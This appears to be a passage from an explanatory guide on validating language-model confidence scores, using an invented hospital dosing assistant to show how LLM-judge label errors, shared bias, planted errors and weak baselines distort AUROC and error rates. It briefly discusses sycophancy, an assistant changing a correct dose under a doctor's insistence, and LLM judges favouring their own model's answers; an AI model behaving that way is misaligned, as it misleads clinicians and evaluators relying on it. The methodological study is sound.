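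Their argument is strongest against claims to have detected deliberate deception, and a hospital often doesn't need to detect that. They accept that ordinary behavioural tests can measure sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The invented hospital could ask its assistant for a dose, have a doctor insist on a different one without giving new information, and record whether the answer changes. A pharmacist can label that result from the transcript without deciding what the assistant believed.

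## What happens when the reference judgements are wrong?

Pharmacists, adjudicators and LLM judges will all get some verdicts wrong. How much this harms a pilot depends on how many mistakes they make and on which answers. If a tired pharmacist misreads one answer in twenty, whatever the assistant's confidence, the results become less clear. If an LLM judge is lenient towards the same answers that the assistant scores highly, the score looks better than it is. This is shared bias, in which one factor, such as an answer being short, influences both the measure and the errors in the reference judgements.

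### Errors unrelated to the score

Suppose the invented hospital's pharmacists are short of time, so an LLM judge marks all 1,000 answers. The judge passes 95% of the correct answers (its sensitivity) and fails 80% of the incorrect ones (its specificity), so it wrongly passes the other 20%. These rates are the same at every level of confidence.

| Invented dosing assistant | Answers | Correct | Judge passes (average) | True accuracy | Accuracy by the judge |
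|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or above 0.90 | 600 | 570 | 547.5 | 95% | 91.25% |
| Below 0.90 | 400 | 230 | 252.5 | 57.5% | 63.1% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 80% | 80% |

The measured overall accuracy is exactly right, because the judge fails 40 correct answers and passes 40 incorrect ones. ECE also stays at 0.056, because the assistant looks overconfident in both groups under either set of labels, which makes ECE equal to mean confidence minus overall accuracy. A hospital that checked only these two figures would conclude that the judge works well.

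But the measured error rate above the threshold is now 8.75% instead of 5%, and the hospital might abandon a workable plan because of it. The judge fails only 5% of correct answers, but because there are 570 correct answers above the threshold and only 30 wrong ones, more than half of the answers it fails there are correct (28.5 of 52.5, on average).

AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.71. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove a general result about such errors. Let $P$ be the share of passed answers that are really correct and $N$ the share of failed answers that are really incorrect. AUROC compares a passed answer with a failed one. With probability $PN$ both labels are right and the comparison is genuine. With probability $(1-P)(1-N)$ both are wrong and the comparison runs backwards. Otherwise the two answers are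 both correct or both incorrect, and the score ranks them no better than a coin toss. Adding these up and simplifying gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{observed}}=\tfrac12+(P+N-1)\left(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-\tfrac12\right).$$

For the invented judge, $P$ is 760/800 = 0.95 and $N$ is 160/200 = 0.80, so the AUROC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by a quarter, from 0.28 to 0.21. The shrinkage does not depend on the confidence score, so if the hospital compared five scores on the same answers, all five AUROCs would move towards 0.5 by the same factor and, given enough answers, keep their order. Errors of this kind therefore have little effect on a comparison between scores, but they matter if the hospital has set a minimum AUROC.

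*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for labels that flip at random with probability $p$, in which the observed AUROC is the true one times $(1-2p)$, plus $p$. With 10% of labels flipped, the invented assistant's AUROC would fall from 0.78 to 0.725. However, the formula is exact only if half the answers are correct. When 800 of 1,000 are correct, the same flip rate labels 80 correct answers as errors, alongside 180 real errors, and AUROC falls to 0.69. The hospital therefore has to label answers more carefully when the assistant is more accurate.

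### Errors that share a cause with the score

Suppose the invented judge has the same sensitivity and specificity but makes its mistakes on different answers. It favours short answers, and the assistant's confidence is also higher for short answers. The judge still fails 40 correct answers and passes 40 incorrect ones, but all 40 of the correct answers it fails are below the threshold, and the incorrect answers it passes include all 30 that are above the threshold.

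The judge then passes all 600 answers above the threshold and 200 of the 400 below. Measured accuracy above the threshold is 100%, and measured AUROC is 0.875 when the true value is 0.78. The judge's overall accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, so the hospital could not detect the problem from them.

The bias can also be in the other direction. Santilli and colleagues show that AUROC comes out too high if the reference tends to pass high-confidence wrong answers, and too low if it tends to fail high-confidence correct ones. Scoring methods differ in how their scores relate to length, vocabulary or whatever else causes the errors, so the distortion differs between methods and can change their ranking. Collecting more answers makes the wrong ranking more precise but does not correct it.

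### How answer length distorts comparisons

Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They applied eight scoring methods to the answers of four small open models on four question sets, and labelled the answers in seven ways. Some labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, some from a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, and some from language models acting as judges.

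Word overlap depends heavily on length. A common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, divides its length by the length of each text, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting false answers, includes a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with the reference answer "1813". A model that correctly gave the year in a twelve-word sentence would score 2/13, or about 0.15, and fail at the usual cut-off of 0.3. On another question, the model's wrong answer of "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

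Scores based on the raw probability of the whole answer also penalise length. When a long correct answer gets a low score and word overlap marks it as wrong, the scoring method gets credit for detecting an error that does not exist. Santilli and colleagues found that counting an answer's tokens or characters competed well with real scoring methods under word-overlap labels but came last under labels from LLM judges.

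To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers. LLM judges agreed most closely with the human ratings, and the ranking of scoring methods was also more stable when they supplied the labels. The paper therefore recommends LLM judges, provided they are first checked against human ratings on any new task. However, the raters were told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so they would not have caught a wrong reference answer.

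*The Illusion of Progress*, which has the most striking figures, compared word-overlap labels with labels from an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, for answers from two small open models. The table shows AUROC for one of these models, Mistral-7B, on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a high value means low confidence.

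| Signal | AUROC, word-overlap labels | AUROC, LLM-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Perplexity goes from looking very useful to being only slightly better than chance. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that is the difference divided by the lower value. Relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy rises from sixth to first among the nine signals tested.

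Random errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, would pull every signal's AUROC towards 0.5, but they would not reorder the signals like this. At least one of the two sets of labels must therefore contain errors related to the scores, and the word-overlap set is the more likely one. Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% under word overlap and 39.0% under the judge, so at least a third of the answers that failed on word overlap passed with the judge. In another experiment, the researchers repeated sentences within Mistral's answers up to four times. This added no information, but AUROC under word-overlap labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

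In a check of 200 of Mistral's answers, people also agreed more with the judge (agreement statistic 0.723) than with word overlap (0.142). But the researchers chose answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures show which method to trust when the two conflict. A hospital cannot use them to predict how often GPT-4o-mini will be right in ordinary cases.

The distortion is also much smaller in some settings. When the judge's labels replaced the overlap labels for the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity's AUROC on the same questions fell only from 0.709 to 0.700, and semantic entropy's rose from 0.769 to 0.832 on a set of trivia questions. Showing Mistral five examples of brief answers narrowed the gap for perplexity on NQ-Open to 0.804 against 0.632, probably because its answers then looked more like the references. Overlap labels do not always inflate a score, but a hospital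 with only those labels cannot tell whether they have.

### Choosing labels that favour a method

Researchers can also improve their results just by choosing different labels. To measure the possible gain, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 signals ranked in the top three on a collection of question-answering tests. They counted first with labels averaged over several LLM judges, and then with whichever labelling method favoured that signal most.

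Perplexity made the top three 12.5% of the time with the averaged labels and 44.4% with the favourable ones. That rate rose from 12.5% to 50% for the probability of the least likely token, and from 31.2% to 56.2% for answer length. Thirteen of the 14 signals improved. A team could get much of this benefit without meaning to cheat, by trying several cut-offs for word overlap and reporting the one with the clearest result. The hospital should ask a vendor how it labelled the answers behind any AUROC it quotes, and whether it chose the labels before seeing the scores.

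LLM judges allow the same kind of selection, because their verdicts vary with the model, the prompt and random sampling. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating AUROC separately for several judges and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate reached 0.04, which gives a 95% confidence margin of about ±0.08. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten added little benefit. Averaging makes the result depend less on which judges are chosen, but it does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

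They also recommend using tasks with an exact check where possible, such as running code against tests. On one such task, writing text that meets a list of constraints, most LLM judges ranked the signals poorly. A response could meet every constraint while looking nothing like the reference, and only the largest judges with a specially adapted prompt handled this well. A dosing judge could make the same mistake if two regimens are acceptable and the formulary lists only one.

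### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a judge's errors are unrelated to the score, the hospital can undo their effect on accuracy with a short calculation. Let $\theta$ be the true accuracy in a group of answers, $r$ the share that the judge passes, $q_1$ its sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The judge passes a share $q_1$ of the correct answers and a share $1-q_0$ of the incorrect ones:

$$r=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

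Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $r=(q_0+q_1-1)\theta+1-q_0$, and therefore

$$\theta=\frac{r+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

For the invented answers above the threshold, this is (0.9125 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.7125 / 0.75 = 95%. Below the threshold, it is 0.43125 / 0.75 = 57.5%. Both match the true values.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes this formula from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It also shows that the raw pass rate needs no correction when the true accuracy equals $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$. For the invented judge that is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%, which is why the overall figure looked right. The raw rate is too high for any group with lower accuracy and too low for any group with higher accuracy, so the same judge can make a poor system look better and a good one look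 worse.

The correction fails when $q_0+q_1$ equals 1. The judge is then as likely to pass an incorrect answer as a correct one, so its verdicts contain no information about correctness. When the sum is just above 1, the denominator is so small that a slight error in either rate produces a large error in the result.

The formula also fails if the judge's error rates differ between groups and the hospital uses one pair of rates for both. For the invented judge that favours short answers, the formula gives an accuracy of 107% above the threshold and 40% below it, when the true figures are 95% and 57.5%. The hospital would notice that 107% is impossible, but a milder shared bias would produce a wrong but believable figure. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group, and combining the results. The hospital would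 also need separate rates above and below 0.90.

The formula still works when the assistant's accuracy changes, as long as the judge treats correct and incorrect answers as it did before. For example, the hospital could measure the judge's rates on unusually hard questions and then use the judge on ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues compared the formula with other corrections, including one that adds the average difference between human and judge labels to the raw pass rate. In a simulation, the other corrections became biased when accuracy differed between the two sets of answers. But no correction of this kind can help if the human labels are wrong, and none identifies which individual answers the judge got wrong.

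### How precise is the corrected figure?

A hospital would not know its judge's sensitivity and specificity, so pharmacists would have to label some answers to estimate them. Suppose they label $m_1$ answers that turn out to be correct and $m_0$ that turn out to be incorrect, and the judge marks these as well as $n$ other answers. Lee and colleagues approximate the variance of the corrected accuracy as

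$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

The first term shrinks as the judge marks more answers, which costs very little. The other two shrink only as pharmacists label more answers. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The published version also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each proportion to keep the interval reliable in small samples. In 10,000 simulated runs at each of a range of true accuracies, these intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. At all but a few accuracies, uncorrected intervals almost never did.

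Suppose the pharmacists at the invented hospital label 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and find that the judge passes 95 of the correct ones and 20 of the incorrect ones. If these rates also hold for the 600 answers above the threshold, the corrected accuracy for those answers is 95%, with an interval from about 89% to 100%. That interval is too wide to be much use, because it allows for an error rate of about 11%.

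The pharmacists would get a more precise estimate without the judge. If they checked 200 random answers from above the threshold themselves and found 95% correct, the interval would run from about 92% to 98%. Lee and colleagues also give a more efficient way to divide the labels, which here means about 168 correct answers and 32 incorrect ones. That narrows the margin from about 6 percentage points to 5, which is still wider than the 3 points from direct checking.

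Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using, assuming that it can mark unlimited answers and that human labels are scarce. A judge helps most when the accuracy being estimated is near 50%, because a small human sample is least precise there. By their condition, adding the invented judge to the human labels would improve the estimates of accuracy overall and below the threshold, but not above it. The hospital's pharmacists should spend their time on the answers above the threshold, because its plan depends on them.

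Real judges can fall short in the same way. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

### When the judge resembles the assistant

An LLM judge from the same model family as the assistant could easily share its mistakes. If both have learned the same wrong maximum dose, the assistant may give it with high confidence and the judge may mark it correct. The judge's errors would then be concentrated among answers above the threshold, as in the invented case where measured accuracy above the threshold was 100%. Santilli and colleagues warn about the extreme version, in which one model acts as the judge and also helps to compute the confidence score. They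 expect this to make the score look better than it is, though less so if the judge rarely makes mistakes. Giving the judge the formulary entry should help, because it can then check the dose against the entry instead of relying on what it has learned.

The study's prompted judge was a large Qwen2.5 model, and a smaller Qwen2.5 model wrote all 450 of the answers that people rated. The judge still agreed well with people, as did a judge from outside the Qwen family. But these were short factual answers with a reference to compare against, which leaves a judge little room for favouritism.

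This kind of favouritism is called self-preference, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as the tendency of language models to favour their own responses when they act as judges. It is hard to measure because a model's own answer may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early tests did not separate bias from quality, so a strong model could look biased when it correctly preferred its own answers to a much weaker model's.

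Self-preference also depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports that the bias is clearest when models score or compare free-form text. The paper tested whether four models were less willing to accept a correction to a draft if they had written the draft themselves. A program had verified that each correction was right, and self-preference was weak or absent. Checking a dose against a formulary is more like this task than like rating an explanation for clarity, so the risk is lower if the hospital keeps the judge's question narrow. Using a more capable judge might not help. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

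Self-preference can leave the ranking of scores unchanged. If a judge were equally lenient towards all of the assistant's wrong answers, its specificity would fall and every AUROC would move towards 0.5. The ranking could change if the leniency varied with the score. For example, a judge might be more lenient towards wording to which its own model family assigns high probability. A score based on the assistant's token probabilities would then look better than it should, while one based on agreement between repeated answers might gain less.

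Choosing a judge from another model family reduces these risks, but models from different families can still share a bias toward short answers or the same outdated information about a drug. The hospital can test for shared bias by having pharmacists label a random sample of answers on each side of the 0.90 threshold without seeing the scores or the judge's verdicts. Among the answers the pharmacists label correct, the judge should pass about the same share above the threshold as below it, and the same should hold among those they label incorrect. A clear difference in either group means that the judge's errors are related to the score.

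This test is weakest for answers above the threshold, where the hospital most needs it. Even if pharmacists checked all 600 of the invented answers in that group, they would find only 30 wrong ones. An estimate of the judge's specificity from 30 answers has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a judge that appeared to catch 80% of the errors might catch only two-thirds.

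## Which comparisons show that a measure tracks reliability?

Once it has reference judgements, the invented hospital can test whether the assistant's confidence is higher when its answers are correct. One good result would not be enough to show that the confidence score tracks reliability, because the score might separate correct from incorrect answers for a reason that has little to do with reliability. Psychologists have the same problem with personality tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores predict how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. To find out which, researchers need further comparisons, such as whether the scores also predict sweating when the students' finances are threatened.

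Five kinds of comparison are useful in a pilot, and each can expose a different fault.

| Kind of evidence | What the hospital compares | Result that would count against the score |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Confidence on correct and incorrect answers | Confidence is about the same on both |
| Known-groups | Confidence on groups of answers that differ in accuracy | The groups get similar confidence |
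| Convergent | Confidence and other measures of correctness | The measures barely agree |
| Discriminant | Confidence and measures of something else, such as fluency | The score follows fluency as closely as correctness |
| Incremental | Confidence and simple information, such as the type of question | The simple information works as well |

Many AI benchmarks come with little evidence of this sort. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52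 after correcting for chance) on the 46 articles reviewed twice. The percentages cover benchmarks of every kind, from coding to reasoning.

### Correct against incorrect answers

Cronbach and Meehl call a study criterion-oriented if it compares a test with an outcome the test should predict. For a confidence score, the outcome is whether the answer is correct.

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) makes this comparison for 12 models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models answered 655 medical licensing questions, each in its original form and two rewordings, and gave the options confidence scores totaling 100%. According to the abstract, mean confidence was only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points higher on correct answers than on incorrect ones. But in the detailed results, Llama-3-70B was 5.9 points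 more confident when correct, and four models were more confident when wrong, by up to 1.9 points. In the invented example, mean confidence is 0.885 on correct answers and 0.739 on incorrect ones, a gap of 14.6 points.

The gap between the mean scores of correct and incorrect answers has to be judged against the spread of the scores, because a score can discriminate well even when the gap is small. If every correct answer scored 0.96 and every incorrect one 0.95, the gap would be one point but the AUROC would be 1. For GPT-4o, the gap was 5.4 points and the standard deviations were 14 and 16 points. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, the AUROC would be about 0.60, which is too low to help much in choosing which answers to check.

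The poor result might be due to the models or to the way they reported their confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested two scores on the same answers: the confidence the model stated, from 0 to 100, and the probability it gave to the letter it chose. The study put 2,522 US medical licensing questions to nine models in May and June 2024.

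| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Token probability did better for all nine models. For GPT-4o, roughly seven in ten answers scored above the cut-off that best separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Of these, 98% were correct, compared with 66% of the answers below it. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same questions, so these figures probably overstate the difference slightly.

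The finding is strong evidence that these models' probabilities contained information missing from their stated confidence. It is weaker evidence for a dosing assistant that writes sentences, because a sentence's probability depends on its length and wording, whereas the exam answers were single letters. Bentegeac and colleagues also had to leave out Claude and Gemini, because their suppliers did not provide token probabilities at the time. ConfidenceBench, described earlier, found large differences in stated confidence among newer models, so a hospital should not assume that either study's figures apply to the model it is buying.

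### Groups that should differ in reliability

A second approach compares groups of answers whose accuracy differs for a known reason. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a scale of attitudes towards the church, which Thurstone and Chave tested on church members and people who did not go to church. Attendance is not the same as attitude, but the scale would have been in serious doubt if the two groups had scored alike. Some overlap in scores is also desirable, because a scale that separated the groups perfectly might just be measuring attendance.

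The cleanest comparison for the invented hospital is to run the assistant on the same questions with and without access to the formulary. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) describes PsiloQA, a question set whose makers similarly withheld the text a model needed to answer. If the dosing assistant's accuracy fell from 80% to 60% without the formulary, but its mean confidence fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, the confidence score would be of little help on a day when the formulary search failed.

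Pharmacists can also make questions unanswerable, such as by deleting a child's weight from a question where the dose depends on it. Confidence in any specific dose should then drop sharply. Matched pairs that differ only in the missing fact are best, because a score that followed length would pass the test if the unanswerable questions were all shorter. The panel also needs a rule for replies that ask for the weight, which are correct but don't give a dose.

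Rare cases are another choice, and the hospital can pick them from its prescribing records before anyone looks at the scores. But it has to confirm that the assistant is less accurate on them, because a rarely used drug with one fixed dose may be easier than a common drug whose dose must be adjusted for age, weight and kidney function.

Comparisons between languages and patient groups are also needed because a score can work well for one group and badly for another. In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, the AUROC of Phi-3-Mini's token probability was 0.71 on the US exam but 0.56 on one from mainland China, and for Llama 3.1-8b it fell from 0.73 to 0.59. The exams cover different material, so language may not be the only cause. Testing the same questions in translation would separate the effect of language from that of content.

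The hospital should check the error rate above the threshold separately for each patient group. In the invented example, 600 answers score at least 0.90, and 30 of them are wrong, or 5%. If 500 of those answers were about adults and 100 about children, with 15 errors in each group, the error rate would be 3% for adults and 15% for children. A hospital that saw only the overall 5% might approve the score for use in a children's ward.

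Finally, the pharmacists can record how sure they are of each verdict. Ideally, the assistant would be less confident on questions where the pharmacists are unsure, but this is the weakest of the group comparisons. A pharmacist may be unsure about an obscure interaction that the assistant quickly finds in the formulary. The reference judgements are also most likely to be wrong where the pharmacists are unsure, so the panel's errors could cause a disappointing result.

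### How easy errors flatter a score

The choice of test cases can also change a result, even when the assistant stays the same. Cases that are easier or harder than those in actual use give a misleading picture of performance, which is known as the spectrum effect.

Suppose 120 of the invented assistant's 200 errors are obvious, such as a tenfold overdose, and 80 are subtle, such as a normal adult dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Of the obvious errors, 116 score below 0.90 and 4 score above it. Of the subtle errors, 54 score below 0.90 and 26 score above it. The table shows the results if the hospital tests the score on all 800 correct answers but only some of the errors.

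| Errors in the invented test | Share of errors below 0.90 | AUROC | Error rate at or above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 obvious | 97% | 0.84 | 0.7% |
| 80 subtle | 68% | 0.69 | 4.4% |
| All 200 | 85% | 0.78 | 5.0% |

The AUROC for obvious errors is calculated by pairing each of the 800 correct answers with each of the 120 errors, which gives 96,000 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 570 × 116 = 66,120 of them, and the scores tie in 570 × 4 + 230 × 116 = 28,960. Counting each tie as half a pair gives 80,600 / 96,000, or 0.84.

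Testing only on obvious errors raises the figure slightly, from 0.78 to 0.84, but it cuts the measured error rate above the threshold from 5% to 0.7%, because 26 of the 30 errors there are subtle. A hospital that tested this way would think its plan about seven times safer than it is.

Medical researchers see the same effect in diagnostic tests. In a case-control design, they might compare patients with advanced cancer to healthy volunteers. A blood test can separate these groups well and still do poorly in a clinic, where doctors use it on people with vague symptoms, some with early cancer and others with another illness. The closest equivalent for AI is a test set of clearly correct answers and planted errors.

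Planting errors is tempting because real ones are scarce and take a lot of work to find. Belikova and Rykov distinguish natural errors, which a model makes during its ordinary task, from synthetic errors, which researchers create. Semi-natural errors fall in between, because the model makes them itself but under conditions that researchers chose to provoke them. The hospital's test without the formulary would produce semi-natural errors. They are real mistakes, but their mix will differ from that on the wards.

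Several recent studies suggest that planted errors are often easier to detect than natural ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a text classifier to find hallucinations. They measured it by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that contain errors with the share of errors flagged. The classifier scored 99.6% on HaluEval, where researchers had prompted a model to write false answers, but only 66% to 69% on two sets of natural errors.

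Some of that drop may have other causes. HaluEval has far more examples to learn from. Half its answers also contain errors, compared with 29% and 35% in the other two sets, and a higher error rate makes a high F1 easier to get. Flagging every answer would score 67% on HaluEval and 45% and 52% on the others. But a classifier that made almost no mistakes would score close to 100% at any of these error rates, so the different error rates cannot explain the drop.

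Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, set a detector based on similarity of meaning to catch about 95% of errors, then counted its false alarms. When the errors were answers swapped in from other questions, it raised no false alarms. On RAGTruth, a collection of natural errors, it flagged 88% of the sound answers. Sinha also reports a 100% false alarm rate on HaluEval and treats its errors as real, although researchers prompted a model to produce them. Sinha's detector failed on these planted errors, but the same errors were trivial for the trained classifier. How easy an error is to detect depends on the detector as well as on how the error came about, so a hospital can't assume that errors that are hard for one score will be hard for another.

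The type of planted error matters too. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted 450 errors in 150 academic papers and had a language model look for them. The errors included typos, changes that reversed a sentence's meaning, and absurd insertions. The model most often missed the plausible errors, which are also the most likely to occur in practice.

*HalluPeer* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It trained detectors only on errors that a language model had planted in scientific peer reviews, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 genuine errors. One detector found all 20, but its false positive rate was 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, there were about 250 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in ten was right. With only 20 errors, a detector that misses one in eight on average could also find them all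 by luck. Training on planted errors may therefore be reasonable, but the final test needs natural ones.

The invented hospital should base its main result on ordinary ward questions, taken in the order they arrive. It can then add planted errors that are dangerous but too rare to appear naturally in the sample, such as a lethal overdose, and report those results separately.

### Agreement with other measures

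If two measures capture the same property, they should agree. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argues that this agreement is stronger evidence when the methods differ. Two measures that work in nearly the same way will agree even if both are wrong. For example, two confidence scores calculated from the same ten sampled answers will both reflect any quirks in those samples.

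Measures of hallucination often fail this test. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six groups of metrics on four datasets, covering 37 open models from five families, all from 2024 or earlier. Most of the correlations between metrics were weak, and on one group of datasets a metric of factual consistency correlated negatively with GPT-4's verdicts. On average, GPT-4's verdicts matched human labels best.

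The weak correlations are partly expected, because some of the metrics count words shared with a reference answer while others check whether a source supports the answer, and an answer can do well on one and badly on the other. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when an expected correlation fails to appear, either test may be flawed, or the assumption that they measure the same thing may be wrong. Human labels help to distinguish these explanations. The consistency metric performed at about chance level against human labels, so its problem was more than a difference in definitions.

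Kulkarni and colleagues also found uninformative agreement between metrics. On two datasets where most answers contained hallucinations, the consistency metric and another metric gave the same correct verdict more than 80% of the time because both flagged every answer. A correlation or a chance-corrected statistic such as kappa would have shown this, but raw agreement did not.

Confidence scores can disagree just as badly. *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026), which calls uncertainty quantification for language models "just unsupervised clustering", listed the 10% of questions on which each of three scores showed the least confidence. The scores were semantic entropy, a related method that maps the similarities between sampled answers, and the model's own probability that its answer is true. Any two lists shared about 15% to 37% of their questions, compared with about 10% for two random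 lists. The comparison covered only one model and one question set. Still, a hospital that swapped one of these scores for another would send largely different answers to its pharmacists.

### Separating correctness from fluency and general ability

A measure can also correlate too strongly with measures of something else. Campbell and Fiske describe a 1930s test of social intelligence with parts on memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states. These parts correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, no more strongly than they correlated with parts of a test of mental alertness. The data provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

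To find such problems, Campbell and Fiske propose measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulating all the correlations. Suppose the invented hospital is considering using a language model's ratings of answers to measure truthfulness. The pharmacists and the model each rate the answers for truth and fluency.

| Invented correlations | Pharmacists: truth | Pharmacists: fluency | Model: truth |
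|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists: fluency | 0.20 | | |
| Model: truth | 0.45 | 0.40 | |
| Model: fluency | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The model's truth ratings largely reflect how well an answer is written. They correlate at 0.45 with the pharmacists' truth ratings, but almost as well with the pharmacists' fluency ratings (0.40) and much better with the model's own fluency ratings (0.70). The pharmacists' two ratings correlate at only 0.20, so true answers in this set are not much more fluent than false ones. To confirm that the writing affects the model's truth ratings, the hospital could reword some answers more clumsily without changing the dose and see whether their ratings fall.

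General ability causes the same confusion in comparisons between whole models. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so a new measure of truthfulness may correlate with every other benchmark just because they all track size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that the usual statistical methods for extracting underlying abilities from many benchmark scores often produce a stand-in for model size. The MASK benchmark passed a test of this kind, since more computing power was associated with greater accuracy but less honesty. If a vendor's truthfulness ranking matches the general capability ranking, the vendor has not yet shown that its measure captures anything else.

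### Simple baselines

Even a score that passes all these tests may be unnecessary if simpler information predicts reliability just as well. Hunsley and Meyer (2003) quote the psychologist Sechrest's demand that a test do better than brief case histories, simple biographical data and short interviews to count as useful. Psychologists call this improvement over simpler information incremental validity. For a confidence score, the simpler alternatives are a constant score, the type of question and the length of the answer.

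Suppose 700 of the 1,000 invented questions are routine and 300 are rare, and the assistant makes 70 errors on the routine ones and 130 on the rare ones. The hospital has time to check 400 answers. With a constant score, the hospital can only choose answers at random. With the question type, it can check the answers to all the rare questions and to 100 random routine ones. With the confidence score, it checks every answer that scores below 0.90.

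| How the invented hospital chooses 400 answers to check | AUROC | Errors caught | Errors among the other 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (constant score) | 0.50 | 80 | 120 (20%) |
| Rare questions first | 0.72 | 140 | 60 (10%) |
| Lowest confidence first | 0.78 | 170 | 30 (5%) |

An AUROC of 0.78 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the hospital could reach 0.72 by sorting questions into two piles by type. The score still halves the number of errors that get through for the same amount of checking, which may well be worth having. If the hospital compared the score only with random checking, it would credit the score with avoiding 90 errors, although sorting by type alone avoids 60 of them.

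The hospital should test answer length in the same way, because length is easy to measure and can affect both the score and the mistakes in the reference judgements. It should rank the answers from shortest to longest and from longest to shortest, and check both rankings against the pharmacists' labels. If length does nearly as well as confidence, the hospital can use length instead, or test whether combining the two works better.

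Baselines can also reveal a faulty test set. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) built one that measures only how closely an answer's wording resembles the reference answer, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. This baseline can't be used on live questions because it needs the reference answer, but it shows that a detector can score highly on HaluEval just by picking up differences in wording. In four of the six collections the paper studied, the prompt itself contained both a correct and a false answer.

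On RAGTruth, where models wrote their answers freely, all 22 detection methods had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57. The paper concludes that none of them clearly beat chance. The test set had only about 100 of these answers, which gives each AUROC a margin of error of around 0.12, so some methods may have a modest ability that the test was too small to show. On another collection of freely written answers, however, two methods trained on the model's internal states reached 0.91.

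Researchers often use regression to test whether a score adds to a baseline. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show that such analyses produce very high rates of false positives when the measures are unreliable, and that larger samples can make this worse. For example, if a pharmacist quickly grades each question as easy, medium or hard, the grades capture difficulty only roughly. A confidence score that only tracks difficulty will capture some of what the grades missed, so it will appear in the regression to add something beyond difficulty.

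This does not matter much if the hospital only wants to catch more errors, because the score improves on the grades it has. But to support a claim that the assistant can sense its own mistakes, researchers need a better measure of difficulty, or pairs of equally difficult questions on which the assistant got one right and one wrong.

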